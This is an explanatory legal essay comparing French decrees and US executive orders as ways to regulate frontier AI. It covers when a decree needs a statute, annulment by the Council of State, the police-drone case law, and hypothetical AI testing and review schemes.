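# Executive orders on frontier AI and the need for a statute: French decrees and US orders compared

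## Executive orders, decrees and statutes

Governments can make rules about artificial intelligence (AI) through a statute passed by the legislature or through an act of the executive (the president or prime minister, with the ministries and agencies below). The best-known executive act is the executive order in the United States and the decree in France. Both can take effect within days, but both are easier to undo than a statute, because a court may cancel them or a later government may withdraw them. US federal policy on the most capable AI models has so far come largely from presidents and departments while Congress discussed bills, so how long executive acts last now matters in practice to AI companies and to anyone who relies on those acts for safety.

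### Who issues what

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, Congress passes bills and the president signs or vetoes them, but two-thirds of each house can override a veto. In France, the legislature is Parliament, which consists of the National Assembly and the Senate. Under the French Constitution (in English in the Constitute Project's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)*), the president has fifteen days to promulgate a new statute and may ask Parliament to debate it again, but cannot veto it.

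An executive order is a written, published directive from the US president to the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, according to *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Richards, 2021). Few people dispute the power, however, and presidents have used it since George Washington asked the heads of departments for an account of their affairs. Under a procedure John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the White House budget office and then to the Attorney General, whose lawyers check that it is legal. Some presidents have skipped these steps, which carries no legal consequence. A presidential proclamation or memorandum has the same force as an executive order if it rests on the same power.

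A decree is a legal act signed by the French president or prime minister. Some decrees only appoint an official, but those that bear on AI policy set general rules. *Qu'est-ce qu'un décret ?* (2022), a page on the French government's information site Vie publique, explains that the president signs decrees debated in the Council of Ministers (the cabinet) and the prime minister signs the rest, in some cases after a compulsory consultation of the Council of State. Everyday rule-making in France is therefore the responsibility of a prime minister whom the National Assembly can vote out of office. A US president signs executive orders alone and faces no such vote.

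French lawyers also sort decrees by their relation to statute. An implementing decree fills in the details of a statute. Vie publique explains in *Comment les lois sont-elles exécutées ?* that some statutes need one before they can operate and others do not. An autonomous decree does not rest on a statute and deals with matters that the Constitution does not reserve to Parliament. The nearest US equivalent is an order that rests on the president's own constitutional powers, which in practice mostly means foreign relations and the armed forces. Richards found that few orders on domestic matters rest on those powers alone.

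### Legal basis and enabling statutes

The legal basis of an act is the constitutional or statutory provision that gives an authority the power to adopt it. Executive acts in both countries need one, and drafters normally cite it at the top. A French decree opens with *visas*, lines that list the relevant statutes and earlier decrees, and a US order opens with a more or less specific statement of the president's authority. Harry Truman invoked his constitutional position as commander in chief when he ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in 1948. In April 2020, Donald Trump ordered steps to keep meat plants running under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence.

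The Defense Production Act is an enabling statute, one that authorises the executive to make rules or orders on a subject. According to the LSU Law Center's *Rule Making*, a federal agency can do only what Congress empowers it to do, although Congress often writes in broad terms. That breadth leaves room for argument about whether an old statute covers a new technology.

Congress can also authorize an executive order after the fact. In 1923 President Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska by executive order and included land under water, possibly without the power to do so. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress had ratified the order when it passed the Alaska Statehood Act, so it no longer mattered whether Harding had had that power. In France, Article 38 of the Constitution allows Parliament to authorize the government in advance to legislate by *ordinance*, for a limited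 time, on matters that normally need a statute.

### Struck down by a court or withdrawn by a successor

An executive act usually ends early because a court sets it aside as unlawful or because a later government disagrees with it and withdraws it. People who call an order fragile tend not to distinguish between the two, although the remedies differ.

A court acts only if somebody sues, and its judges must decide whether the act was lawful, regardless of its merits as policy. The Council of State (Conseil d'État) advises the French government on bills and certain decrees, and it is also the country's highest administrative court, according to its overview, *The Council of State*. As a court, it can annul a decree, which cancels it for everyone, in principle as if it had never existed.

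Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), courts review the actions of US federal agencies and set unlawful ones aside, a remedy called vacatur. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the APA, so opponents of an executive order often sue the agency that carries it out. The classic example of a president losing in court is from 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

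Executive orders do not lapse when a president leaves office, but the next president can revoke one immediately by issuing a new order, without consulting Congress, going to court or showing a legal fault. Richards traces one such order through four presidents. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that nobody could make them join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009, each because he disagreed with his predecessor. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, but only by statute, and in practice it is mostly new presidents who revoke orders.

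An executive order can be lawful and still not last. Suppose a US president tells a federal laboratory to offer free security testing to any AI developer that asks, using money the laboratory may lawfully spend this way. A court would find little to object to, because the president is directing the government's own staff and no company has to do anything. But if the next president thinks the programme is a waste, they can end it on their first day in office.

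If one line of the order were changed to require every developer to submit its models for testing or pay a fine, and no statute authorised this, a developer who sued would very probably win, even if the next president wanted to keep the scheme.

Congress could give the compulsory version and its fines a legal basis by passing an enabling statute that lets the president require the tests. But a later president could still stop requiring them, because a statute that grants a power seldom requires the president to use it. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the testing duty into the statute. Only Congress could then remove the duty, though a hostile administration might enforce it weakly. Richards allows for the same exception, saying that presidents may normally revoke a predecessor's order unless Congress has codified it (put its content into a statute). So "a statute behind the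 order" can mean either a grant of power or a rule that Parliament or Congress has itself enacted, and a government worried that its successor will drop the rule needs the latter.

### Why governments have acted on frontier AI by order

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. As the technology advances, a model can stop meeting this definition without changing. The term is broader than the US legal label "covered frontier model", which the National Security Agency assigns based on a model's cyber capabilities. Three US acts come up often in arguments about how to govern frontier models.

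- Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, was Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.
- Executive Order 14409 is Trump's order of 2 June 2026, in which he told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining the cyber capabilities of frontier models before wider release.
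- The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence, in this case for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Their legal bases differ. In Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump claimed authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a particular statute. Commerce named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter's legal backing as "novel and uncertain" because users of an online model receive its answers, not the model itself.

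The usual reason for acting by order is speed. Developers replace their best models within months, and legislatures rarely move that fast. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with the government's approval according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Commerce letter arrived three days later, and Anthropic then cut off access for all users. The executive can also undo its own act without waiting for an election. Before the end of June, Commerce had allowed a list of trusted partners to regain access, as the law firm Mayer Brown reported in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls in a statement carried by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5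 export restrictions*.

A French bill on the ordinary timetable would barely have started in that time. The first house cannot begin its floor debate until six weeks after the bill is introduced, and the second must wait another four weeks after receiving it. The government can avoid these delays by using an accelerated procedure, but each house must still read the bill at least once. If the two houses cannot agree on a text, the government may ask the National Assembly to decide alone, but only after a joint committee has tried to settle the matter and each house has read the bill again. Congress has no such timetable, and in early June 2026 it had got as far as a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal AI framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

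The argument from speed is good but can be overstated. New York and California had already passed laws on frontier models by then, so legislatures can act on this subject when they want to. Commerce moved in three days only because Congress had passed a statute eight years earlier, which suggests that a broad enabling statute and a quick response work well together. An order signed quickly may also be carried out slowly. The White House finalised the voluntary framework under Order 14409 in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Politics also matters. Trump wrote in Order 14409 that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and a president with that view has less reason to ask Congress for binding powers.

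An executive act on frontier AI may need a statute to survive a challenge in court or to outlast the government that issued it. The common formula that French decrees are void without a statute is too broad. It was fairly accurate before 1958. According to a fact sheet from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, the government's power to make rules was then essentially a power to apply statutes. Article 37 of the 1958 Constitution lets the executive regulate whatever falls outside the domain of statute, which Article 34 largely defines.

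## When a French decree needs a statute

The 1958 Constitution divides rule-making by subject, so whether a decree on AI needs a statute depends on what the decree would do to people and companies, not on how important or contentious the topic is.

### Articles 34, 37, 21 and 38

Article 34 requires Parliament to make the rules itself on some subjects and only to lay down the basic principles on others. In the Constitute Project's translation, the first group includes the fundamental guarantees that protect citizens' civil liberties, the obligations that national defence places on people and their property, serious crimes and other major offences with their penalties, criminal procedure, taxes, and the creation of new categories of public bodies. The second group includes employment, education, the environment, property, and civil and commercial obligations. On these subjects the government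 can do the rest by decree, so a prime minister can write a good deal of employment law without Parliament.

The list doesn't mention software, so lawyers have to work out which entry a rule about drones or AI models touches. Constitutional amendments occasionally lengthen the list, as one on abortion did in March 2024 (WIPO Lex, 2024).

Article 37 leaves to the executive all matters not reserved for statute. If Parliament has legislated on one of these matters, the government may amend the provision by decree. For statutes passed since 1958, the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews statutes, must first agree that the matter is one for regulation. Under Article 41, the government can raise the same objection to a member's bill while Parliament is still debating it. Putting a rule in a statute therefore gives it little protection from later governments unless the matter is reserved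 for statute. A minor advisory committee, for example, would probably not qualify.

Article 21 makes the prime minister responsible for carrying out statutes and gives the office the general power to make regulations, except for the decrees the president signs. The prime minister may delegate some of these powers to ministers.

A government that wants to move quickly on a reserved subject can ask Parliament for a time-limited power to issue ordinances under Article 38. The Council of Ministers adopts them after consulting the Council of State. An ordinance takes effect on publication, but it lapses if the government does not introduce a ratification bill in Parliament by the date set in the enabling statute. Once the power to issue ordinances expires, only Parliament can amend the parts of an ordinance that deal with reserved subjects.

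Even with this authority, the government has to settle the reserved matter in the ordinance itself. In February 1960 Parliament authorised ordinances to maintain order, and that August the government issued one that let it set the status of national police officers by later decrees. Article 34 reserves the fundamental guarantees of civil servants to statute, and the Council of State objected in *Fédération nationale des syndicats de police* (1961) that the ordinance did not determine the officers' guarantees but left the government free to regulate them as it chose.

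### Implementing and autonomous decrees

An implementing decree can be unlawful because Parliament left open a question that only a statute may answer, or because the decree goes further than its statute permits. The prime minister issues an autonomous decree directly under Articles 21 and 37, and a court reviewing it compares its provisions with Article 34.

A prime minister who adopts by decree a provision that belongs to Parliament acts without power, a defect that French lawyers call *incompétence*. *De l'incompétence*, a treatise chapter that the *Revue générale du droit* put online in 2020, explains that nobody can cure this defect by consent, because the law assigns administrative decisions to particular authorities in the public interest. Parties to a private lawsuit, by contrast, may waive the rules on which local court should hear them, because those rules exist mainly for their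 benefit. Lack of power always leads to annulment, but the decree still applies until a court annuls it or the government withdraws it, which is another reason why "void without a statute" is a poor description.

### Nationwide police measures

Under one large exception, older than the 1958 Constitution, the national government can take some police measures without a statute. In French administrative law, "police" means keeping public order in a broad sense, including road safety.

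The exception comes from a dispute over a driving licence. On 10 March 1899 President Émile Loubet signed a decree that made every driver carry a certificate of competence. *L'essentiel du droit administratif général*, a student textbook, calls the decree the first French highway code and notes that no statute authorised it. In December 1913 the prefect of police in Paris withdrew the certificate of a driver named Louis Labonne, who went to the Council of State. Labonne challenged only the decree, arguing that the president had no right to create the certificate or provide for its withdrawal, since statutes had given road safety to the departments and the communes.

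The Council of State rejected the challenge in *Labonne* (1919). It held that the head of state could decide, under his own powers and without delegation from Parliament, which police measures must apply throughout the country. Local authorities remained free to add rules. Because motoring was dangerous, the decree could require a permit, and the authority that granted the permit could withdraw it for serious breaches of the traffic rules. According to the textbook, the case is still good law under the 1958 Constitution, though Article 21 has moved the power to the prime minister.

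Prime Minister Édouard Philippe went much further on 16 March 2020. Citing the exceptional circumstances of the Covid-19 epidemic, he issued a decree that forbade people to leave home, except for listed reasons, from noon the next day. Parliament declared a state of health emergency by statute on 23 March, and Philippe reissued the restrictions that day in a new decree under the statute. *Association La Quadrature du Net, Ligue des droits de l'homme* (2020), a Council of State order on police drones, describes this sequence. The sequence suggests that the government was willing to act alone for a week but did not want to rely on its own powers for longer.

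The Constitution also has emergency provisions. Under Article 36, the Council of Ministers can declare a state of siege, but only Parliament can extend it beyond twelve days. Article 16 gives the president exceptional powers when the nation faces a serious and immediate threat and the constitutional authorities can no longer function properly. A dangerous AI model would not by itself stop Parliament or the government from working, so Article 16 is of little use against one.

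### General principles of law

Outside the reserved subjects, the prime minister must still respect the general principles of law, which the courts have recognised even where no legislation contains them. In the leading case, *Syndicat général des ingénieurs-conseils* (1959), a union of consulting engineers asked the Council of State to annul a decree of 25 June 1947 that gave architects the exclusive right to design buildings in French overseas territories.

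The decree did not need a statute, because in 1947 the head of government could regulate by decree overseas what only Parliament could settle in mainland France. The Council of State held that this power still had limits. The head of government had to obey the statutes that applied in the territories and the general principles that follow, in particular, from the Constitution's preamble. Those principles apply to every rule-making authority "even in the absence of legislative provisions". The engineers still lost, because the court found that the architects' monopoly did not infringe any of the principles seriously enough to make the decree unlawful.

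The 1947 decree predated Article 37, so it was not an autonomous decree under that article, but the reference to every rule-making authority covers such decrees too. *Droit administratif français* (2013), a textbook, takes the ruling to apply to whoever holds the power to make regulations. The Council of State explained in a *Séminaire sur les principes généraux du droit* (2018) that a few of the principles, such as equality, have constitutional value, so Parliament must respect them too. It follows that Parliament can depart from the others. A decree that would set aside an ordinary general principle may therefore need a statute, even on a subject that Article 34 does not reserve for Parliament.

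A French decree needs a statute when it settles a matter that the Constitution reserves to Parliament, mainly in Article 34. The statute must contain the main elements of the rules where Article 34 reserves the rules, and the basic principles where it reserves only those. The prime minister can regulate any other subject without a statute, and can also impose police measures that public order requires across the whole country. In both cases, the decree must respect the Constitution, EU law, the statutes in force and the general principles of law.

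### Police camera drones, 2020 to 2024

The police's use of drones shows how the rule works when officials adopt a technology before anyone has written rules for it. On 18 March 2020, the day after the lockdown began, the Paris police started flying a camera drone to look for gatherings. They flew one drone at a time from a fleet of fifteen and filmed for an average of two to three hours a day. The press revealed the flights on 25 April. A week later, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'homme asked the Paris administrative court to stop the flights. The court refused on 5 May, and they appealed to the Council of State.

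The police put their practice into writing only on 14 May, the day before the hearing. Their note specified a flying height of 80 to 100 metres, a wide-angle view without zoom, and no memory card. The Council of State's judge for urgent cases accepted that flights within these limits would not in themselves be a serious and manifestly illegal breach of liberty. But the drones had a zoom lens, could fly lower, and had no device to prevent the identification of people on the ground, so their images were personal data. Under France's 1978 data protection statute, the state needed a ministerial order or a decree, issued after an opinion from the data protection authority (CNIL), before it could process such data for public security. The state had neither, so on 18 May the judge ordered it to stop until it either adopted such a text or fitted the drones with technology that made identification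 impossible.

The order did not require a new statute. The judge was ruling on an urgent request and had to find only a manifest illegality, and the absence of any text established one. The government then asked the Council of State, in its role as legal adviser, whether an order or decree under the 1978 statute would be enough. The *Avis relatif à l'usage de dispositifs aéroportés de captation d'images* (2020) of 20 October concluded that it would not. Drones can move and fly close over public and private places, so their use could affect privacy and, with it, the guarantees that protect civil liberties. The police might also use the footage as evidence, which is a matter of criminal procedure. Article 34 reserves both subjects to statute, so only Parliament could set the main conditions for balancing privacy against public order, as it had already done for fixed security cameras and police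 body cameras. The opinion listed what the statute should settle, including the purposes of filming, who could film, how long the police could keep the images and how they would inform the public.

Meanwhile the Paris police had tried the technical solution, adding software that automatically blurred people before the images reached the command room. They went on filming demonstrations. La Quadrature du Net sued again and lost in the Paris court on 4 November, but the Council of State reversed that ruling on 22 December 2020. It held that blurring was only one step in a process that began when the drone collected identifiable images, so the police were still processing personal data without a text authorising it. It suspended the use of drones to watch gatherings in Paris until there was such a text. The suspension was a provisional measure, not an annulment, and required only urgency and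 a serious doubt about legality.

Parliament then passed a statute, but the Constitutional Council struck down its drone provisions too, in *Loi pour une sécurité globale préservant les libertés* (20 May 2021). *Commentaire, Décision n° 2021-834 DC du 20 janvier 2022* (2022), the Council's official commentary on its next drone case, explains why. The police could have used drones against any offence, however minor, and municipal officers could have used them to enforce any order a mayor made. The statute did not limit the area under surveillance or the number of drones, and it set a maximum duration only for municipal police. For most public-order work, the police did not have to show that other methods were inadequate. The Council objected to the combination of these gaps, not to police drones as such.

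Parliament adopted a stricter version on 16 December 2021, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 20 January 2022. The Council struck out a trial of drones by municipal police and a power to fly drones for up to four hours in an emergency without the prefect's authorisation. The statute of 24 January 2022 lists six purposes and requires a written, reasoned authorisation from the prefect. Each authorisation lasts at most three months or, for a demonstration, only as long as the demonstration itself. The statute forbids sound recording, facial recognition on the drones and permanent surveillance.

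The government adopted the implementing decree on 19 April 2023. The associations challenged it at once, arguing among other things that it left too much to internal instructions, which each ministry would write for its own officers. On 24 May the judge for urgent cases refused to suspend the decree. According to the court's press release, *Emploi de drones à des fins de maintien de l'ordre* (2023), the judge found that the statute did not require the decree to include those operational details. In the full challenge, *Ligue des droits de l'homme* (2024), an association called Dataring also argued that the decree was inconsistent with the statute, whose list of purposes did not allow the police to use footage for training. *French Conseil d'État authorises the use of drones by law enforcement agencies* reports that the Council of State dismissed the challenges on 30 December 2024.

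La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme won in 2020, when the police had no legal text to rely on, but lost in 2024 against a decree that applied a detailed statute. The state took nearly three years to get from the first court order to the decree. Parliament had to write the limits on surveillance into the statute itself, and its first attempt left out too many of them.

### A 30-day review of new models, with fines

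Suppose a prime minister signs a decree requiring developers to submit every frontier model to a government body thirty days before release or pay a fine of up to €10 million, and no statute mentions such a review.

The waiting period restricts freedom of enterprise. For a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, it probably also restricts freedom of expression. Both are civil liberties, and Article 34 reserves their fundamental guarantees to statute. The drone opinion suggests that the threshold for requiring a statute is fairly low, since the Council of State asked only whether the filming was liable to affect such guarantees.

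The fine falls under the entry on serious crimes and other major offences. That entry leaves out petty offences, so a decree can create one, but the Criminal Code caps the fine for a first petty offence at €1,500 for a person and €7,500 for a company. A fine of that size is too small to make a frontier developer delay a release.

Describing the review as a defence measure would not avoid the need for a statute, because Article 34 also reserves for statute the obligations that national defence places on people and property. Calling it an experiment would not help either. Article 37-1 allows experimental provisions in both statutes and regulations, for limited purposes and a limited time, but nothing in its wording lets a regulation cover a subject that belongs to Parliament.

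The government's best argument would be *Labonne*, in which the Council of State let the president require a driving licence nationwide in 1899, when the car was a new and dangerous machine and no statute required one. The analogy is decent, but the Council of State decided the case decades before Article 34 existed. In *Daudignac* (1951) it annulled a mayor's rule that street photographers needed a permit, because the mayor could regulate the trade but could not make it depend on permission. The drone opinion is a bigger obstacle, since the police were filming for the kind of public-order purpose that *Labonne* covers and the Council of State still wanted a statute. *Labonne* might support a short nationwide ban, until Parliament could meet, on one model that criminals were using to attack hospitals. It is unlikely to support a permanent licensing scheme.

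Parliament would therefore have to pass a statute or authorise an ordinance. The drone rulings indicate that the legislation would need to specify which models the review covers, what the reviewers may demand, how long they may delay a release and the maximum fine. A decree could then settle details such as the format of a submission.

Even a statute might not be enough, because of the EU's AI Act. The Act is an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state and prevails over national statutes as well as decrees. Its first recital says that it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises the restriction. A recital is not binding by itself, and this one mentions AI systems, whereas the imagined review concerns models. But the Act also has a chapter of duties for providers of general-purpose models,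 and Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce that chapter. A separate French review of the same models before release would be hard to reconcile with these provisions.

France could reply that, under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The EU Court of Justice reads such exceptions narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it aims to protect national security. A review confined to models that the French armed forces or intelligence services use would have a good chance of qualifying for the exception. A general review of commercial models would probably fail even with a French statute behind it, and a government that wanted one would have to seek it at EU level.

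### An advisory council on AI

The prime minister can create an advisory council on AI by autonomous decree. The council gives opinions, which ministers can ignore, and it cannot fine or delay anyone. The closest entry in Article 34 covers the creation of categories of public legal entities, which does not apply to a committee inside the administration without legal personality of its own. The council's costs, like any other government spending, must come from a budget that Parliament has voted.

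The French government created the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital policy, by a decree of 29 April 2011. In 2025, the government turned it into a council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique.

A decree would no longer be enough if it also let the council demand internal safety reports from developers and enter their premises. Those powers affect property and privacy, so the provisions that create them would need a statute, although the rest of the decree could probably stand. The AI Act does not prevent a member state from taking advice, but it requires each state to name national authorities to supervise AI systems. If France gave that job to the council, a statute would have to grant it the powers to inspect and penalise.

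### A voluntary testing agreement

The French government hardly needs a decree for a voluntary testing scheme like the one Trump ordered in the United States in June 2026. A ministry can sign an agreement with a developer under ordinary contract law, whose basic principles Parliament has already enacted. Neither side owes anything it has not accepted, and a developer that declines pays no fine. A decree could still be useful for naming the testing laboratory and offering every developer the same terms, which would also meet the principle of equality. When the government set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, in January 2025, it brought existing public bodies together without creating a new legal entity.

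Under the drone order, if the testers examined real users' conversations with a model to find threats to public security, the state would be processing personal data and would need at least a ministerial order, issued after an opinion from the CNIL. Tests using prompts that the laboratory wrote itself would avoid this problem. The agreement also could not release a developer from its duties under the AI Act.

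How voluntary the scheme is in practice also matters. If ministries refused contracts to any developer that would not submit its models, the agreement would work much like an obligation for companies that depend on public customers. A developer that lost a contract this way could argue that the government had imposed a condition without the power to do so, and had treated it unequally. That argument would be considerably stronger if the decree itself contained the condition than if a few officials preferred to buy from companies that had agreed to the tests.

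## How the French Council of State annuls a decree

The main way to challenge a decree issued without a required statute is the action for excess of power (*recours pour excès de pouvoir*), in which the applicant asks a court to annul an administrative act because it is unlawful. The applicant does not have to show that the state owes them money or broke a contract.

### Who can sue, where and when

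The Council of State is the first and last court for challenges to decrees, ministers' regulations and general circulars, under Article R. 311-1 of the Code of Administrative Justice, which the textbook *L'essentiel des institutions administratives* sets out. Most other disputes with the French administration start in a local administrative court and may then go to appeal. In 2025, 1,781 of the 10,809 cases the Council of State registered were first-instance cases, according to its annual report, *Rapport public 2025*. The Council of State also advises on many decrees before the government adopts them, so its rules bar members who gave the advice from judging the same text.

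An applicant must have an interest in the annulment, and French courts interpret this requirement generously. A company that has to obey the decree qualifies easily. An association or a trade union qualifies if the decree affects the cause or people its articles commit it to defend. In *France Nature Environnement* (2024), for example, an environmental federation and a bird protection league sought the annulment of a 2022 decree on pesticides in protected natural areas. A citizen who merely dislikes a decree does not qualify. Suing is cheap because applicants do not need a lawyer for this action. In the summer of 2023 the Council of State received more than 10,000 identical challenges to a single decree. It closed them in December by an order stating that there was nothing left to decide.

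An opponent has two months to challenge a decree directly, normally from its publication in the *Journal officiel*, the official gazette. After that, they can attack it only indirectly, according to *Séance n° 7*, a Université Paris 1 course sheet for law students.

Most of the procedure is in writing. The applicant and the ministry exchange arguments, one member of the court studies the file, and another, the public rapporteur, gives an independent opinion at the hearing on how the court should decide. Filing a challenge does not suspend the decree. First-instance cases, excluding urgent requests, took an average of 11 months and 18 days in 2025, and a decree on AI could govern several model releases in that time.

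### The grounds

The Council of State listed what it checks when somebody challenges a regulation in *Fédération des finances et affaires économiques de la CFDT* (2018), usually called *CFDT Finances*:

- Lack of power (*incompétence*). A decree that needed a statute and had none falls here.
- Defects of form and procedure. The government skipped a compulsory consultation, for example, or a minister who should have countersigned did not.
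- Misuse of power (*détournement de pouvoir*). The authority used its power for a purpose other than the one for which it held it. A minister who delayed a foreign AI model on safety grounds, when the real aim was to give a French competitor time to catch up, would commit this fault. It is hard to prove.
- Unlawful content. The rules conflict with a higher norm, such as the Constitution, EU law, a statute or a general principle of law.

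The judges must raise a lack of power themselves if the applicant has overlooked it. They can also annul a single article if the rest of the decree makes sense without it.

Once a statute exists, the applicant's argument depends on how the decree departs from it. If the decree creates an obligation that only Parliament could create and that the statute does not mention, the applicant still argues lack of power. If the decree contradicts the statute, the applicant argues that the decree's content is unlawful. Dataring made this second argument, without success, about the use of police drone footage for training.

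The applicant can also challenge the statute itself. Since March 2010, any party to a court case has been able to argue that a statutory provision infringes the rights and freedoms that the Constitution guarantees. If the argument is serious enough, the Council of State refers it to the Constitutional Council, as it did 35 times in 2025. That year the Constitutional Council ruled on 37 such questions and found 19 of the provisions unconstitutional. An implementing decree can therefore lose its legal basis years after Parliament passed the statute. A complaint that Parliament left too much to the government can succeed in this procedure only if the omission itself harms a constitutional right.

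Applicants can also lose when they argue that the government needed a statute. Article 53 of the Constitution requires a statute to approve some international agreements, and opponents of a 2025 Franco-British agreement on Channel crossings argued that it was one of them. The Council of State held on 30 December 2025 that no statute was necessary, according to its *Bilan d'activité 2025*.

### What annulment does

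Annulment also benefits people who never sued. According to the teaching materials *La sortie de vigueur de l'acte administratif unilatéral* (Cossalter, Lavot and Motte, 2020), the act disappears both for the future and retroactively. If the decree had repealed an earlier one, the earlier one normally comes back into force.

Treating an annulled text as if it had never existed can cause chaos when people have relied on it for years. This problem arose after the minister approved several unemployment insurance agreements on contributions and benefits in 2003, and associations defending the unemployed challenged the approvals. In *Association AC !* (11 May 2004), the Council of State found that the approval procedure had been irregular and that some clauses were illegal. If the approvals had never existed, there would have been no legal basis for the contributions workers had paid or the benefits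 unemployed people had received.

The judges restated the principle that annulment is retroactive, then created an exception. After weighing the interests at stake and the applicants' right to an effective remedy, a court may limit this retroactive effect if its consequences would be manifestly excessive. It can treat some or all of the act's past effects as final, or postpone the annulment. People who had already gone to court by the day of the judgment keep the benefit of the annulment. In the unemployment case, the Council of State let past effects stand and postponed part of the annulment to 1 July 2004, which gave the minister about seven weeks to adopt valid approvals.

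*Le pouvoir de modulation du juge administratif* (Boulineau, 2022) says that retroactive annulments sometimes had disastrous effects before 2004, and that the new power to soften them lets judges reconcile legality with legal certainty. But nobody knows in advance which annulments a court will soften. Boulineau asks in the subtitle whether the judge has become unpredictable and a master of time.

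If the Council of State annulled a decree requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, on the ground that only Parliament could impose that duty, it might leave the decree in force for six months so that Parliament could pass a statute, particularly if hospitals or banks were using the reports. It would have less reason to let the government keep a fine it had collected without a statute.

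### Urgent suspension

An applicant who cannot wait a year can ask a single judge to suspend the decree until the court decides the main case. The applicant must show urgency and a serious doubt about the decree's legality, as in the second drone case, and must also have filed the main challenge. Suspension is not retroactive. The Council of State received 242 requests for suspension as a court of first instance in 2025, up from 149 in 2024.

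Another urgent procedure protects fundamental freedoms. Applicants can use it without filing a main challenge, but they must show a serious and manifestly illegal infringement. The judge must in principle rule within 48 hours. La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme used this procedure in the first drone case.

Suspending a mandatory waiting period could well count as urgent for a developer with a finished model, since a competitor may release a better one in the meantime, but financial loss alone is often not enough. The judge looks for serious and immediate harm and weighs it against the public interest in keeping the rule. If the government could point to a credible danger from the model, it would have a decent chance of keeping its decree in force until judgment, even if it later lost.

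### How often challengers win

The outcome figures in *Rapport public 2025* cover all cases the Council of State decides as a first-instance court except urgent requests. They include cases about individual decisions and do not count decrees separately. Of 1,240 such cases in 2025, the applicant won wholly or partly in 163, or 13.1%. The Council of State rejected 906, sent 19 to an administrative court, and closed the other 152 because the applicant withdrew or there was nothing left to decide. The success rate was 19.8% in 2021 and 10.4% in 2024.

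These figures are only a rough guide to the risk for a decree on AI. Many applicants have weak cases, and the Council of State's advisers catch some illegal provisions before the government publishes them. A decree that plainly regulated a reserved matter without a statute would be much more vulnerable to annulment than average.

### Challenges after the two months

A regulation keeps applying to new situations, so French law gives opponents two ways to challenge an unlawful one after the two-month deadline.

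The plea of illegality (*exception d'illégalité*) is a defence. A company fined under a five-year-old decree can ask the court to cancel the fine, arguing that the decree is unlawful. If the court agrees, it cancels the fine, but the decree formally remains.

The other way is to ask the government to repeal the decree and then challenge its refusal. In the leading case, *Compagnie Alitalia* (1989), the Italian airline had asked the prime minister to repeal old rules on value added tax that it considered contrary to a European directive. The Council of State held that an authority must grant a request to repeal an unlawful regulation, whether it was unlawful from the start or became so because the law or the facts changed. The airline won in part. Article L. 243-2 of the code on relations between the public and the administration now contains this duty. If the applicant wins, the court can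 order the government to repeal the text, but the repeal applies only to the future.

Until 2018 it was unclear how far late challengers could complain about the way the government had adopted a text. *CFDT Finances* concerned a decree of 29 March 2017 listing the jobs that certain public bodies could give to contract staff instead of civil servants. On 25 May a trade union federation asked the prime minister to repeal the part on the national industrial property office, and in September it challenged the refusal. It argued that the government had not properly consulted the civil service council, and that the published decree matched neither the draft the government had sent to the Council of State nor the version the Council had approved.

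The judges refused to consider either complaint. After the two months, a challenger can still argue lack of power, misuse of power or unlawful content, but not defects of form or procedure. The federation also lost on the content, because the office's work required expertise in industrial property that no existing corps of civil servants was required to have.

*Les cas d'ouverture du recours pour excès de pouvoir* (2019) notes that the ruling drew a lot of commentary. It protects people who rely on an old regulation from losing it over a missed meeting. But if a government skips a consultation, the regulation can now be challenged on that ground for only two months, and outsiders may not find out in time.

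For a government that wants to regulate AI by decree, the lack of a statute is therefore a much more lasting problem than the lack of an opinion. If the prime minister adopted a decree in 2027 without a compulsory opinion from the data protection authority (CNIL), a developer fined in 2030 could not challenge the decree on that ground. If the decree covered a matter reserved for statute, the developer could still argue that the prime minister lacked the power to adopt it, and any company affected by the decree could ask for its repeal. Parliament could end the problem by passing a statute, because the government has no duty to repeal a decree that is no longer illegal.

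### Texts that bind nobody

Governments and regulators also steer companies through guidelines, warnings and press releases. French courts used to refuse most challenges to such texts on the ground that they had no legal effect. Circulars with mandatory wording were an exception, which the Council of State redefined in *Duvignères* (2002).

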